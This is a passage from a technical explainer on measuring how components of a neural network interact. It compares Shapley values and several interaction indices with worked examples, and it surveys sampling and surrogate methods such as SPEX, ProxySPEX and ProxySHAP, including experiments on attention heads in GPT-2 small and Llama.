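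Their training procedure also tests joint removals. On each input, it marks some subcomponents as unnecessary, then searches for the combination whose removal changes the output most. If two subcomponents can each replace the other, the procedure is penalized for marking both as unnecessary, because removing both would change the output.

Splitting an attention score into pairs explains why one position has a high score, but it does not account for the softmax. It therefore does not show what happens when that score falls and another position with the same information receives the weight.

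## What do Shapley values and interaction indices measure?

Attribution patching and its corrections estimate a component's effect while everything else stays in one state. The Shapley value instead averages the effect of adding a component to every possible subset of the others. This can detect components that one-at-a-time tests miss, but the average doesn't show whether they cooperate, back each other up or work independently. Interaction indices are meant to recover that information by scoring pairs and larger groups, though different indices can assign opposite signs to the same interaction.

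### Averaging over all orders

Lloyd Shapley proposed the value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a game among players who cooperate. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe it as a random process. Applied to components, it starts with all of them switched off and switches them on one at a time in a random order. Each component gets credit for the change in output when it comes on. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all orders:

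$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T)\big].$$

N is the set of all n components, and v(T) is the output when only the components in T are active. The fraction is the share of orderings of the components in which exactly the members of T come before i.

In the earlier example with three components, A and B can each supply a signal that C needs. A changes the output only if it comes on after C and before B. This happens in one of the six orders and changes the output by 2, so A's Shapley value is 2/6, or 1/3. B also gets 1/3, and C gets 7/3. Noising and denoising A both gave zero, so here the Shapley value detects two components that both tests miss.

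It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the output with everything active minus the output with nothing active.
- Symmetry: two components that make the same difference to every coalition get the same value.
- Dummy: a component that never changes the output gets zero.
- Linearity: if the output is a sum of two functions, a component's value is the sum of its values for each.

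Because Shapley values are linear, an attention head's Shapley value for a logit difference is its value for one logit minus its value for the other.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, recommend an equivalent formula as more intuitive:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{m(T)}{|T|}.$$

A group's Möbius coefficient is what the group adds beyond the smaller groups inside it. The Shapley value splits each coefficient equally among the group's members. A gets half of the 2 for A and C, and a third of the −2 for all three, so its Shapley value is again 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

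### Equal values for opposite mechanisms

Splitting every interaction equally discards the information about which interactions there were. Three different mechanisms can give identical Shapley values:

| How A and B combine | v(A) | v(B) | v(A, B) | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Sum with weights of 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

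In the AND, a component gets 0 if it is turned on first and 1 if it is turned on second, while in the OR it gets 1 if first and 0 if second. With only two components, the Shapley value is the average of the gain from restoring a component and the loss from ablating it. The interaction is the difference between that gain and that loss, so averaging removes it. The three mechanisms respond differently to ablation, but a researcher can't predict the response from the two Shapley values of 1/2 alone.

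Shapley values can also be zero for components that matter. In an XOR of two components, each adds 1 if it is turned on first and subtracts 1 if it is turned on second, so both have a Shapley value of zero.

Enouen and Liu generalize this limitation by proving that Shapley values are enough to decide every hypothesis about a family of functions only if none of those functions contains an interaction.

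### Why there are so many indices

To score a pair, start with the four-run formula and keep some set T of other components active throughout:

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T).$$

T is the background. For a larger group S, Δ_S v(T) is the corresponding alternating sum over all subsets of S. Most indices average these differences over backgrounds. A positive score still roughly indicates an AND and a negative one an OR, according to *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018).

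The four Shapley axioms don't determine a unique set of scores when pairs are scored as well as single components. Suppose the output is 1 only if A, B and C are all active. By symmetry, every component must get the same score x and every pair the same score y. If all the scores must add up to 1, then 3x + 3y = 1, which has infinitely many solutions. Each interaction index needs a further requirement to select one.

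Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, used a recursive axiom. For a pair, it sets the interaction equal to i's value when j is always present minus i's value when j is always absent. Starting from Shapley values, this gives the Shapley interaction index:

$$I_{\text{Sh}}(S) = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S} \frac{t!\,(n-t-s)!}{(n-s+1)!}\,\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{t-s+1},$$

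where s and t are the sizes of S and T. The price is that the scores of all groups no longer add up to the output. Single components keep their Shapley values, which already use up the whole total, so the pair scores come on top. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) therefore distinguishes ordinary efficiency from interaction efficiency, in which the scores of all groups together must add up to the total.

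The Banzhaf interaction index gives every background the same weight:

$$I_{\text{Bz}}(S) = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-s}}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{T\supseteq S}\frac{m(T)}{2^{\,t-s}}.$$

The Banzhaf interaction index also satisfies the recursive axiom, but it starts from Banzhaf values, which don't add up to the output even for single components. It does have a merging property, which means that if a researcher treats two components as one, the merged component's value is the sum of their separate values.

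The Shapley-Taylor index, proposed by Dhamdhere and colleagues, restores the total. The researcher chooses a maximum order k, and the index is

$$I_{\text{ST}}(S) = \begin{cases}\Delta_S v(\emptyset) & \text{if } s<k,\\[4pt] \dfrac{k}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\dfrac{\Delta_S v(T)}{\binom{n-1}{t}} & \text{if } s=k.\end{cases}$$

Groups smaller than k keep their own Möbius coefficients. Groups of size k keep theirs and also share the coefficients of all larger groups, much as the remainder of a Taylor series contains all the terms beyond a cutoff. The interaction distribution axiom requires this, so that an interaction among many components doesn't affect the scores of groups smaller than k. The scores add up to the total for every order in which the components can be switched on, so, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* points out,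 they would still add up to it if some orders counted more than others.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from prediction. They look for scores E for all groups up to size k whose sum over the active groups comes as close as possible to the real output:

$$\min_{E}\ \sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subsetneq N} \mu(S)\Big(v(S) - \sum_{T\subseteq S,\ |T|\le k} E_T\Big)^2, \qquad \mu(S)\propto\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

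The fit must be exact when nothing is active and when everything is. At k = 1, the solution is the Shapley value. The authors prove that, among indices defined by such a fit, only this one satisfies the interaction versions of all four Shapley axioms. ("Faithful" here means that the scores fit the outputs, and has nothing to do with the faithfulness of a circuit.)

The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg, from *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022), form a series. It begins with Shapley values at order 1 and ends with the complete Möbius decomposition when the order equals the number of components. At order 2, each pair keeps its Shapley interaction index, and each component gives up half of the scores of all its pairs:

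$$\phi_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j\neq i} I_{\text{Sh}}(\{i,j\}).$$

All five indices keep linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. They differ as follows:

| Index | Do all scores add up to the total? | Do single components keep their Shapley values? | What fixes the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | No | Yes | Recursive axiom, from Shapley values |
| Banzhaf interaction | No | No | Recursive axiom, from Banzhaf values |
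| Shapley-Taylor | Yes | Only at order 1 | Interaction distribution |
| Faith-Shap | Yes | Only at order 1 | Best fit to the outputs |
| n-Shapley | Yes | Only at order 1 | Correction of the Shapley interaction index |

### One three-way AND, several answers

The three-way AND illustrates the effect of these choices. Its only nonzero Möbius coefficient is 1, for the group of all three components. The last two columns of the next table give the output a reader would predict by adding the scores of the active components and pairs.

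| Scores up to order 2 | Each component | Each pair | Implied output, two active | Implied output, all active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficients | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/2 | 7/6 | 5/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 9/4 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1 |
| n-Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Real output | | | 0 | 1 |

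The Möbius coefficients are correct, but the whole effect is at order 3, so a reader who looks only at single components and pairs would conclude that the components do nothing.

Any two of the components produce nothing without the third. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices still give each pair 1/2, because they average the pair's joint effect when the third is absent, which is 0, and when it is present, which is 1. The score can therefore be misread as something the two produce by themselves. The pair scores also add up to 3/2, more than the model's entire output. Dhamdhere and colleagues show that this excess grows with the number of components in the AND. With ten components, the Shapley interaction index gives each of the 45 pairs 1/9, for a total of 5.

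The Shapley-Taylor scores would be the same for a model with three separate pairwise ANDs worth 1/3 each. A reader who inferred such a model from the scores would expect ablating one component to leave a third of the output, but it leaves none.

No component has any effect by itself. Faith-Shap's −1/6 makes each one look harmful, but the negative scores only offset pair scores that are too high. n-Shapley gives the same numbers because the two methods always agree at order 2 when there are three components. With four or more components they differ. In a four-way AND, for example, Faith-Shap gives each pair 3/10 and n-Shapley gives it 1/3.

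Each group of authors has an example that favours its own index. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider three components that each add 1 to the output, plus a bonus c when all three are active. Shapley-Taylor gives each component exactly 1 and each pair c/3. Subtracting Shapley interaction scores, as n-Shapley does, gives each component 1 − c/6, which is negative if c is above 6 even though every component helps. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, which is an arithmetic slip.)

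Tsai and colleagues respond with the example of a team of eleven people. Anyone working alone produces nothing, but in a group of two or more, each person contributes 1 and each pair loses 0.1 through friction. The natural description is about 1 per person and −0.1 per pair, and Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 because it scores individuals only by what they produce alone. It then divides the team's output of 5.5 among the 55 pairs, so each pair gets +0.1, which makes friction look like cooperation.

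The second example is closer to most ablation studies, which keep nearly all of the model active. A component's effect when every other component under study is off may be weak evidence of its role in the intact model.

### The same pair can score positive, zero or negative

The sign of an interaction can depend on the index. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) compares three indices on a game whose output is 1 if at least half of the components are active. With four components, the interaction between any two depends on the state of the other two. If the other two are both off, the pair acts as an AND, with an interaction of +1. If exactly one is on, the pair acts as an OR, with an interaction of −1. If both are on, the output is 1 regardless of the pair, so the interaction is 0.

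The following table shows how much weight each index gives to each situation, and the resulting score.

| Score for the pair | Neither of the others on | Exactly one on | Both on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Möbius coefficient | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | +1/6 |
| Shapley interaction | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 3/10 | 2/5 | 3/10 | −1/10 |
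| Banzhaf interaction | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Ablating the pair in the intact model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These values are all correct, but they measure different aspects of a pair whose interaction depends on which other components are present. The Shapley interaction index of zero is the easiest to misread, because two components that never interact also score zero.

Averaging can also reveal interactions that ablating pairs in the intact model misses. In the earlier example with A, B and C, that method missed A's interaction with C and B's interaction with C. The Shapley interaction index is +1 for each of those pairs and −1 for A and B.

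### Does one signed number conflate cooperation and redundancy?

Aghilar and colleagues argue that a signed score for a pair is the wrong kind of answer, however accurately researchers estimate it. Their solution is to report extremes instead of averages. For component i and background C, let G_i(C) be how much adding i reduces the model's error. They define

$$U_i = \min_C G_i(C), \qquad R_i = G_i(\emptyset) - U_i, \qquad S_i = \max_C G_i(C) - G_i(\emptyset).$$

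Uniqueness (U) is the least the component adds in any background. Redundancy (R) is how far its gain can fall below what it adds alone, and synergy (S) is how far its gain can rise above that. Each pair gets two scores, its largest positive and largest negative interactions over all backgrounds. In the four-component game above, every pair would score 1 on both, so the positive and negative interactions would not cancel out.

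These scores separate the cases that Shapley values confuse, if gains in output stand in for reductions in error:

| | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum with weights of 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | −1 | 2 | 0 |

The XOR row shows a weakness of the redundancy measure. Redundancy is 2 there because a component that helps by itself does harm when the other is present, not because one can replace the other. If a component's gain disappeared only because another component did the same job, its redundancy could not exceed what it adds alone, which here is 1.

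The paper's theorem uses the earlier model of three random bits, which outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Relative to its baseline of 1/2, this model is a three-way AND multiplied by +1/2 or −1/2, depending on the input. The paper states that Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give every pair zero, while the Shapley interaction index gives ±1/4. The zeros are correct only when Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap are computed to order 3 or higher, and they then also assign the full ±1/2 to the triple. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair ±1/6 and Faith-Shap gives each pair ±1/4.

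The objection therefore applies to a single number per pair, but not to indices of every order. The complete list of Möbius coefficients determines the output of every coalition, and if that output is the model's error, the list also determines U, R and S. The paper states that its theorem is not a universal impossibility result, although the abstract is easy to read that way because it says signed pair scores "fundamentally conflate" the three.

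Enouen and Liu prove that Faith-Shap of order k, which lists scores only for interactions up to that order, can settle every hypothesis only if the functions contain no higher-order interactions. The separate scores also lose information. In both a two-way and a three-way AND, every component has the profile 0, 0 and 1, so the profile doesn't show how many partners a component needs or which ones they are.

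On an artificial dataset with known structure, the estimates correlated strongly with the true values for the uniqueness of features (0.98) and the synergy of pairs (0.91), but weakly for redundancy (0.19 for features and 0.26 for pairs). The paper's claim that its scores recover up to 411 times as much signal as signed indices is hard to accept. For the Shapley interaction index on the three-bit model, the paper's own theorem implies a ratio of about 2, because the synergy is 1/2 and the pair score is 1/4.

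### All 1,024 coalitions of ten heads

The same paper applies the scores to ten heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, few enough to run all 1,024 coalitions. It replaces each ablated head's output with the head's average output and measures the logit difference on 30 prompts, repeating this with five sets of prompts. The experiment took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

| Head | Role | Gain with the other nine ablated | Uniqueness | Redundancy | Synergy |
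|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | −0.020 | −0.041 | 0.021 | 0.461 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |

The paper describes L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11 as heads that are almost invisible to activation patching but contribute substantially in combination. This fits L9H9 and L4H11, whose gains by themselves are close to zero but reach 0.534 and 0.441 in the best background. L10H0 is an exception because its gain by itself is −0.235, which is larger in magnitude than the scores of two of the other heads. The negative sign means that L10H0 pushes towards the wrong name when the other nine heads are missing.

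The "patching" in this comparison is also unusual. It ablates nine heads and leaves one active, so a name mover has to work without the S-inhibition heads that steer it away from the repeated name. Standard denoising copies in the head's output from the clean prompt, where the S-inhibition heads were active. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran standard denoising, L9H9 had the largest effect of any head. The comparison shows that L9H9 depends on other heads, but not that activation patching would miss it.

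L9H6 has by far the highest redundancy of the ten heads, at 1.368. It adds only 0.153 by itself, so at most that much of its redundancy can come from other heads making its contribution unnecessary. The remaining 1.214 is the harm it does in its worst background. The paper links this to L9H6's role as a backup, but Wang and colleagues list it as one of the three main name movers.

The pair scores provide better evidence for the objection:

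| Pairs of heads | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |

For the first two rows, one signed number would be enough, and its sign would fit the heads' roles in the circuit. Name movers show sizeable interactions of both signs, which would partly cancel in an average. The paper reports confirming its prediction that redundancy would dominate within both the name movers and the S-inhibition heads, but synergy is higher in both groups in its own figures.

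### Choosing an index

An index fitted to the outputs is the natural choice for predicting ablations that nobody has run. In the three-way AND, Faith-Shap of order 2 is exact for the intact model and the fully ablated one, and wrong by 1/6 for each of the other six coalitions. Shapley-Taylor is wrong by 1/3 for three coalitions, so its total squared error is twice as large. Tsai and colleagues also define a faithful Banzhaf index, which weights all coalitions equally and isn't required to be exact for any of them. It is wrong by 1/8 for all eight, and its total squared error is the lowest possible for scores up to order 2.

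Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) use that index in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* to explain CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They judge an explanation partly by how the score changes as they add or delete parts of the input in the order given by the explanation, so an index built for prediction makes sense. A researcher who plans to ablate only a few components at a time could give more weight to nearly intact coalitions. The fitted scores would still satisfy linearity, and also symmetry if the weights depend only on a coalition's size, but they could violate the dummy axiom.

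Scores should add up to the output if they are used to divide credit, which rules out the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices for dividing credit among groups. Shapley values are enough if only single components need a share. If pairs need one too, Shapley-Taylor is an option. It never gives negative credit to the members of a pure AND, but it scores single components only by what they do alone. With any of these indices, a component's share of the credit doesn't predict the effect of removing it.

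Identifying a mechanism requires more than an average. For a handful of components, the best evidence is the full table of coalition outputs, or equivalently the Möbius coefficients of every order. But ten heads already have 1,023 coefficients, so researchers need a summary. A reasonable summary gives the average interaction, its lowest and highest values over backgrounds, and the backgrounds in which those extremes occur. This distinguishes a pair whose interaction varies between −1 and +1 from a pair that never interacts, and it shows researchers which coalitions to examine. All of these scores need outputs for up to 2^n coalitions of n components, so researchers have to estimate them from a sample for larger sets.

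## How can interactions be estimated without testing every subset?

Testing every coalition of ten heads takes 1,024 model runs, and each additional head doubles that number. For larger sets, researchers run the model on a sample of coalitions and fit a compact function, called a surrogate, that predicts the output for the rest. They can then calculate Shapley values or any interaction index from the surrogate without running the model again.

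A surrogate is usually tested on how well it predicts the model's output for coalitions left out of the fitting. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the output that the predictions explain. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output, and negative for worse ones. Nearly all the tests so far remove pieces of a model's input, such as words or image patches. The same mathematics applies to internal components, but its assumptions might hold for only one of the two.

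### Sparsity and hierarchy

Some assumption is necessary, because the untested coalitions could otherwise have any outputs. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes three. Sparsity means relatively few interactions drive the output. Low degree means each of these interactions involves only a few parts. Hierarchy means that if a large group matters, its smaller subgroups probably matter too.

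Hierarchy seems to rule out features that matter only in combination. Whether it does depends on how we measure the effect of a single part, and the methods here don't measure it by ablating that part in the intact model. They use the Boolean Fourier transform, which assigns a coefficient to every group T:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S\subseteq N}(-1)^{|S\cap T|}\,v(S).$$

This is half the difference between two averages: the average output when an even number of T's members are active, minus the average when an odd number are. For two parts, the coefficients are:

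| How A and B combine | F(none) | F(A) | F(B) | F(A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| AND | 1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | +1/4 |
| OR | 3/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| XOR | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

The pair's coefficient is a quarter of its Banzhaf interaction index. The single coefficients are negative for helpful parts because of the sign convention.

In the OR, ablating either part alone from the intact model does not change the output. Each part's own coefficient is still as large as the pair's, because the transform averages over all coalitions and the other part is missing from half of them. A pure backup pair therefore satisfies the hierarchy assumption, and only the XOR violates it.

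Möbius coefficients contain the same information as Fourier coefficients, but they are hard to estimate from noisy outputs. The coefficient for a group of ten features adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so if those outputs have independent errors of equal size, the coefficient's typical error is 32 times that of a single output. A Fourier coefficient is an average of outputs, so its typical error is smaller than that of a single output.

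### SPEX: making interactions collide on purpose

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), short for Spectral Explainer, finds the large Fourier coefficients without listing every group. It chooses coalitions so that many coefficients add up in known ways, then works out which one dominates each sum.

Take three parts, A, B and C, and suppose the output is the XOR of A and B, so C does nothing. The researcher runs only four coalitions:

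| Active parts | Output | Output after flipping A |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
| A, C | 1 | 0 |
| B, C | 1 | 0 |
| A, B | 0 | 1 |

In these four coalitions, C is active if and only if exactly one of A and B is active. The runs therefore can't distinguish the coefficient of C from that of the pair A, B, and a Fourier transform of the four outputs gives only their sum, which is −1/2. The other three sums are 1/2 for the constant plus the full group A, B, C; 0 for A plus the pair B, C; and 0 for B plus the pair A, C.

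To find out whether the −1/2 belongs to C or to the pair A, B, the researcher repeats the four runs with A's state flipped (last column). Flipping a part reverses the sign of every coefficient whose group includes that part. The sum changes to +1/2, so the coefficient's group includes A and must be the pair.

Eight runs save nothing here, since three parts have only eight coalitions. The method saves runs when there are many parts, provided the researcher doesn't have to flip each one separately. SPEX flips chosen combinations of parts, so that each small group produces its own pattern of sign changes. Kang and colleagues take the combinations from BCH codes, which are error-correcting codes that recover a message when some of its bits arrive wrong. Here the message is the list of a group's members, and the errors are wrong signs caused by smaller coefficients in the same sum. About t log₂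 n flips identify a group among n parts if the number of members plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. The experiments set t to 5, so the basic decoder can tolerate three wrong signs for a pair and none for a group of five.

Two large coefficients may still land in the same sum. SPEX uses three different sets of coalitions because two coefficients that share a sum in one set probably don't in another. After decoding a coefficient, SPEX subtracts it from every sum that contains it. This can leave a single large coefficient in a sum that SPEX couldn't decode before, and it repeats the process until it can't decode any more.

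In the main experiments, each of the three sets contains 256 coalitions. For an input of 1,000 words, SPEX runs the model on each set once without flips and 55 times with them, a total of 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs. Such an input contains about 8 trillion groups of five words. For very short inputs, SPEX needs more runs than testing every coalition would. With 14 parts, it takes 21,504 runs, while testing every coalition would take 16,384.

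The next table gives the average R² on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering questions using several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), and answering questions that require counting or arithmetic (DROP). The third column shows the better of two methods that score each part separately, and the last shows an interaction index fitted to all single parts and pairs.

| Task and input size | SPEX | Single parts only | All pairs |
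|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | too costly |
| Sentiment, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | too costly |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | too costly |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | too costly |

Interactions clearly improve the predictions. On the longest reviews, SPEX recovered an average of 82 coefficients, fewer than the number of words. This small count doesn't establish sparsity, because SPEX returns only coefficients large enough to decode. The unexplained 29% of variation on those reviews could come from many small interactions.

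Kang and colleagues also applied SPEX to a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini got the question wrong 92% of the time. Shapley values attributed the errors mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found an interaction among those two words, "pulling" and "lever". Butler and colleagues report in their 2026 overview that replacing "trolley" with synonyms hardly helped, while replacing all four words brought the failure rate close to zero. These results support the interaction over the individual words as the explanation, but showing that all four words matter together would also require a test that replaces only "pulling" and "lever".

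### ProxySPEX: learning the interactions with trees

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number by relying on hierarchy. It runs the model on random coalitions, in which each part is active half the time, and fits gradient-boosted trees to the outputs. A decision tree predicts an output by checking a series of conditions, such as whether part A is active. Boosting adds many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

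The Fourier coefficients can be calculated directly from a tree. At each question, a group of parts has a coefficient L in the branch where the part asked about is off, and R in the branch where it is on. In the combined tree, the group's coefficient is (L + R)/2, and the coefficient for the group with that part added is (L − R)/2. For example, a tree for A OR B asks about A, predicts 1 if A is on, and otherwise asks about B. The branch with A off has a constant of 1/2 and a coefficient of −1/2 for B, while the other branch has a constant of 1. Combining them gives a constant of 3/4 and coefficients of −1/4 for A, B and the pair, as in the table above. ProxySPEX adds up the coefficients from all the trees and keeps the largest. Around 200 were enough in two tests.

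Butler and colleagues compared it with LASSO, a linear regression that gives each part its own weight and sets small weights to zero. For n parts, they ran the model between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n times, or 4,096 to 16,384 times for a 256-word review.

| Task | Parts | Number of parts | Gain in R² over LASSO, fewest runs | Gain, most runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | words | 256–512 | 28% | 31% |
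| DROP | words | 256–512 | 14% | 19% |
| HotpotQA | sentences | 64–128 | 11% | 26% |
| Image captions (MS-COCO) | image patches and words | 60–85 | 4% | 20% |

SPEX needed 7 to 13 times as many runs to reach the same R² on sentiment and captions. The speedup was smaller, about 3 times on sentiment and 5 times on captions, because fitting the trees also takes time.

To check the hierarchy assumption, the researchers took 20 inputs from each of these two tasks and used SPEX, which doesn't assume hierarchy, to list the groups with the largest Fourier coefficients. For each group on the list, they removed one member at a time and calculated how often the remaining group was also on the list. The average rate was consistently above 80%.

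This average somewhat overstates the support for the assumption. A single word always scores 100% if the constant term is on the list, because removing the word leaves the empty group. A list with the constant, seven single words and two XOR pairs made of other words would score 80%, although neither pair is hierarchical. A stricter measure, which requires every subgroup to be on the list, also supported hierarchy, but its score fell as the list grew longer. Both measures count single words in the same way, so reporting them only for pairs and larger groups would be a better test.

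### The experiment on attention heads

ProxySPEX's one test on internal components used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 231 multiple-choice questions about US history. Butler and colleagues studied the attention heads in three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), with 96 heads in each group. For each group, they ran the model with 5,000 random subsets of heads active and recorded its accuracy on 120 of the questions. This took about two and a half hours on one GPU. They then used the surrogate to choose which heads to keep and tested the reduced model on the other 111 questions.

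The heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen by LASSO or by taking the best of 5,000 random subsets, whether the researchers kept 50%, 66% or 83% of the heads. The reported gains ranged from 1% to 11%. With only 111 test questions, each question accounts for almost a percentage point of accuracy, so the smallest gains are weak evidence on their own.

The surrogate also shows how much of the variation in accuracy comes from single heads and how much from interactions:

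| Layers | Single heads | Interactions within a layer | Interactions across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 14–16 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| 30–32 | 51% | 39% | 10% |

Interactions account for almost half of the variation in the last three layers, and most of them are between heads in the same layer. Those heads run in parallel and don't receive each other's outputs, so their interactions must arise later in the computation. The ablation method could also contribute. It zeroes some heads in a layer and scales up the others to compensate, so with 16 of 32 heads left, it doubles the output of each one left. Removing one more head raises the factor from 2 to 2.13, which changes the contribution of every other active head in that layer. This scaling can't be the whole explanation, because it also applied in early layers, where within-layer interactions were small.

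All heads outside the three chosen layers stayed active. A head in layer 15 would therefore look unimportant if it had a backup in layer 20, and testing more subsets of the 96 heads would not correct this.

### Estimating Shapley and Banzhaf interactions

Researchers who want only a particular index can also estimate it directly from sampled coalitions. SHAP-IQ, a 2023 method, uses every run to estimate the index for every group. For a pair's Banzhaf interaction index, it samples coalitions with equal probability, multiplies each output by +4 if both parts or neither are active and by −4 if exactly one is, then averages the results.

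The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. If the output is always close to 10 and the interaction is −1, each run contributes about +40 or −40, and the researcher needs about 160,000 runs to reduce the typical error to 0.1. KernelSHAP-IQ, a later method, fits a regression instead. Thies and colleagues describe it as accurate but say it needs impractically many runs to fit large numbers of interactions.

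Their own method, ProxySHAP (May 2026), first fits boosted trees and calculates the trees' interactions exactly. It can then apply SHAP-IQ's formula to what the trees got wrong. Because these indices are linear, the interaction in the model is the interaction in the trees plus the interaction in the errors:

$$\phi_S(v) = \phi_S(\hat v) + \phi_S(v-\hat v).$$

If the trees predict the output to within about 0.5, each run contributes about 2 instead of 40, so about 400 runs give the same precision that previously needed 160,000.

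ProxySHAP also computes interactions from the trees faster than ProxySPEX. The prediction at the end of each branch is a rule that applies only if certain parts are active and certain others are not, and a simple formula gives the interactions for each rule. Adding these up takes time proportional to the size of the tree, while ProxySPEX's running time can grow as 4 to the power of the tree's depth.

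The correction doesn't always help, because its noise grows quickly with the size of the groups. For Shapley interactions of order k among n parts, Thies and colleagues prove that the variance can grow as n^(k−1) divided by the number of runs. They recommend the correction for fewer than 30 parts, or when the number of runs is much larger than n^(k−1), which is 9,216 for triples among 96 heads. Even this rule may be optimistic, because when they explained the image-text model CLIP, with about 60 to 72 parts and up to 100,000 runs, correcting the pair scores took about ten times as long and didn't improve them.

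Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP estimated interactions, again between inputs, with lower error than ProxySPEX when the model was run only a few times, and with lower error than KernelSHAP-IQ when it was run many times. For some of the tables, the model under study was itself a set of boosted trees, which favours tree-based methods such as ProxySHAP, but ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of model.

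### Derivatives and learned surrogates

Gradients offer another way to avoid running every subset. Integrated Hessians, which Joseph Janizek, Pascal Sturmfels and Su-In Lee proposed in 2020, moves all the parts together from a baseline to their actual values and adds up the mixed second derivative along the way:

$$\Gamma_{ij} = \delta_i\,\delta_j\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\;\frac{\partial^2 f(x'+\alpha\beta\,\delta)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\;d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

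Here x′ is the baseline and δ is the change from it. For f = ab, with both parts moving from 0 to 1, the result is 1/4. Counting both orders of the pair gives 1/2, although the interaction calculated from four runs is 1. The method assigns the other half to the single parts because all its scores must add up to the change in output.

The method assumes that the function is smooth and that the interaction shows up on the straight line between the two states. The exact interaction also depends on states where one part has changed and the other hasn't, which are not on that line. Networks built from ReLU units, whose response consists of two straight pieces, have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere, so the method needs a smoothed version of the network.

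A surrogate model can supply the derivatives instead. COAR, a 2024 method, fits a linear model to the effects of ablating components, so it assumes that the effects add together. A 2025 workshop paper by Samy Mammeri and Christian Gagné replaces the linear model with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which learns a curve for each connection instead of a single weight. The mixed derivatives of the fitted KAN serve as interaction scores. In preliminary tests on image classifiers, the KAN predicted the effects of ablations more accurately than the linear model.

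Laatu, Bal and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*, apply the idea to classifiers of particle jets. They change the input particles rather than the network's components, despite the title. For each jet, they fit a KAN to 50,000 small random changes and take its second and third derivatives at the unchanged jet. They compare the pairs of particles that interact most in the KAN with the pairs that contribute most to a standard physical measure of how energy spreads within a jet. For jets with two cores, the rank correlation was about 0.3 for a transformer that receives information about pairs of particles and about 0 for a plain transformer.

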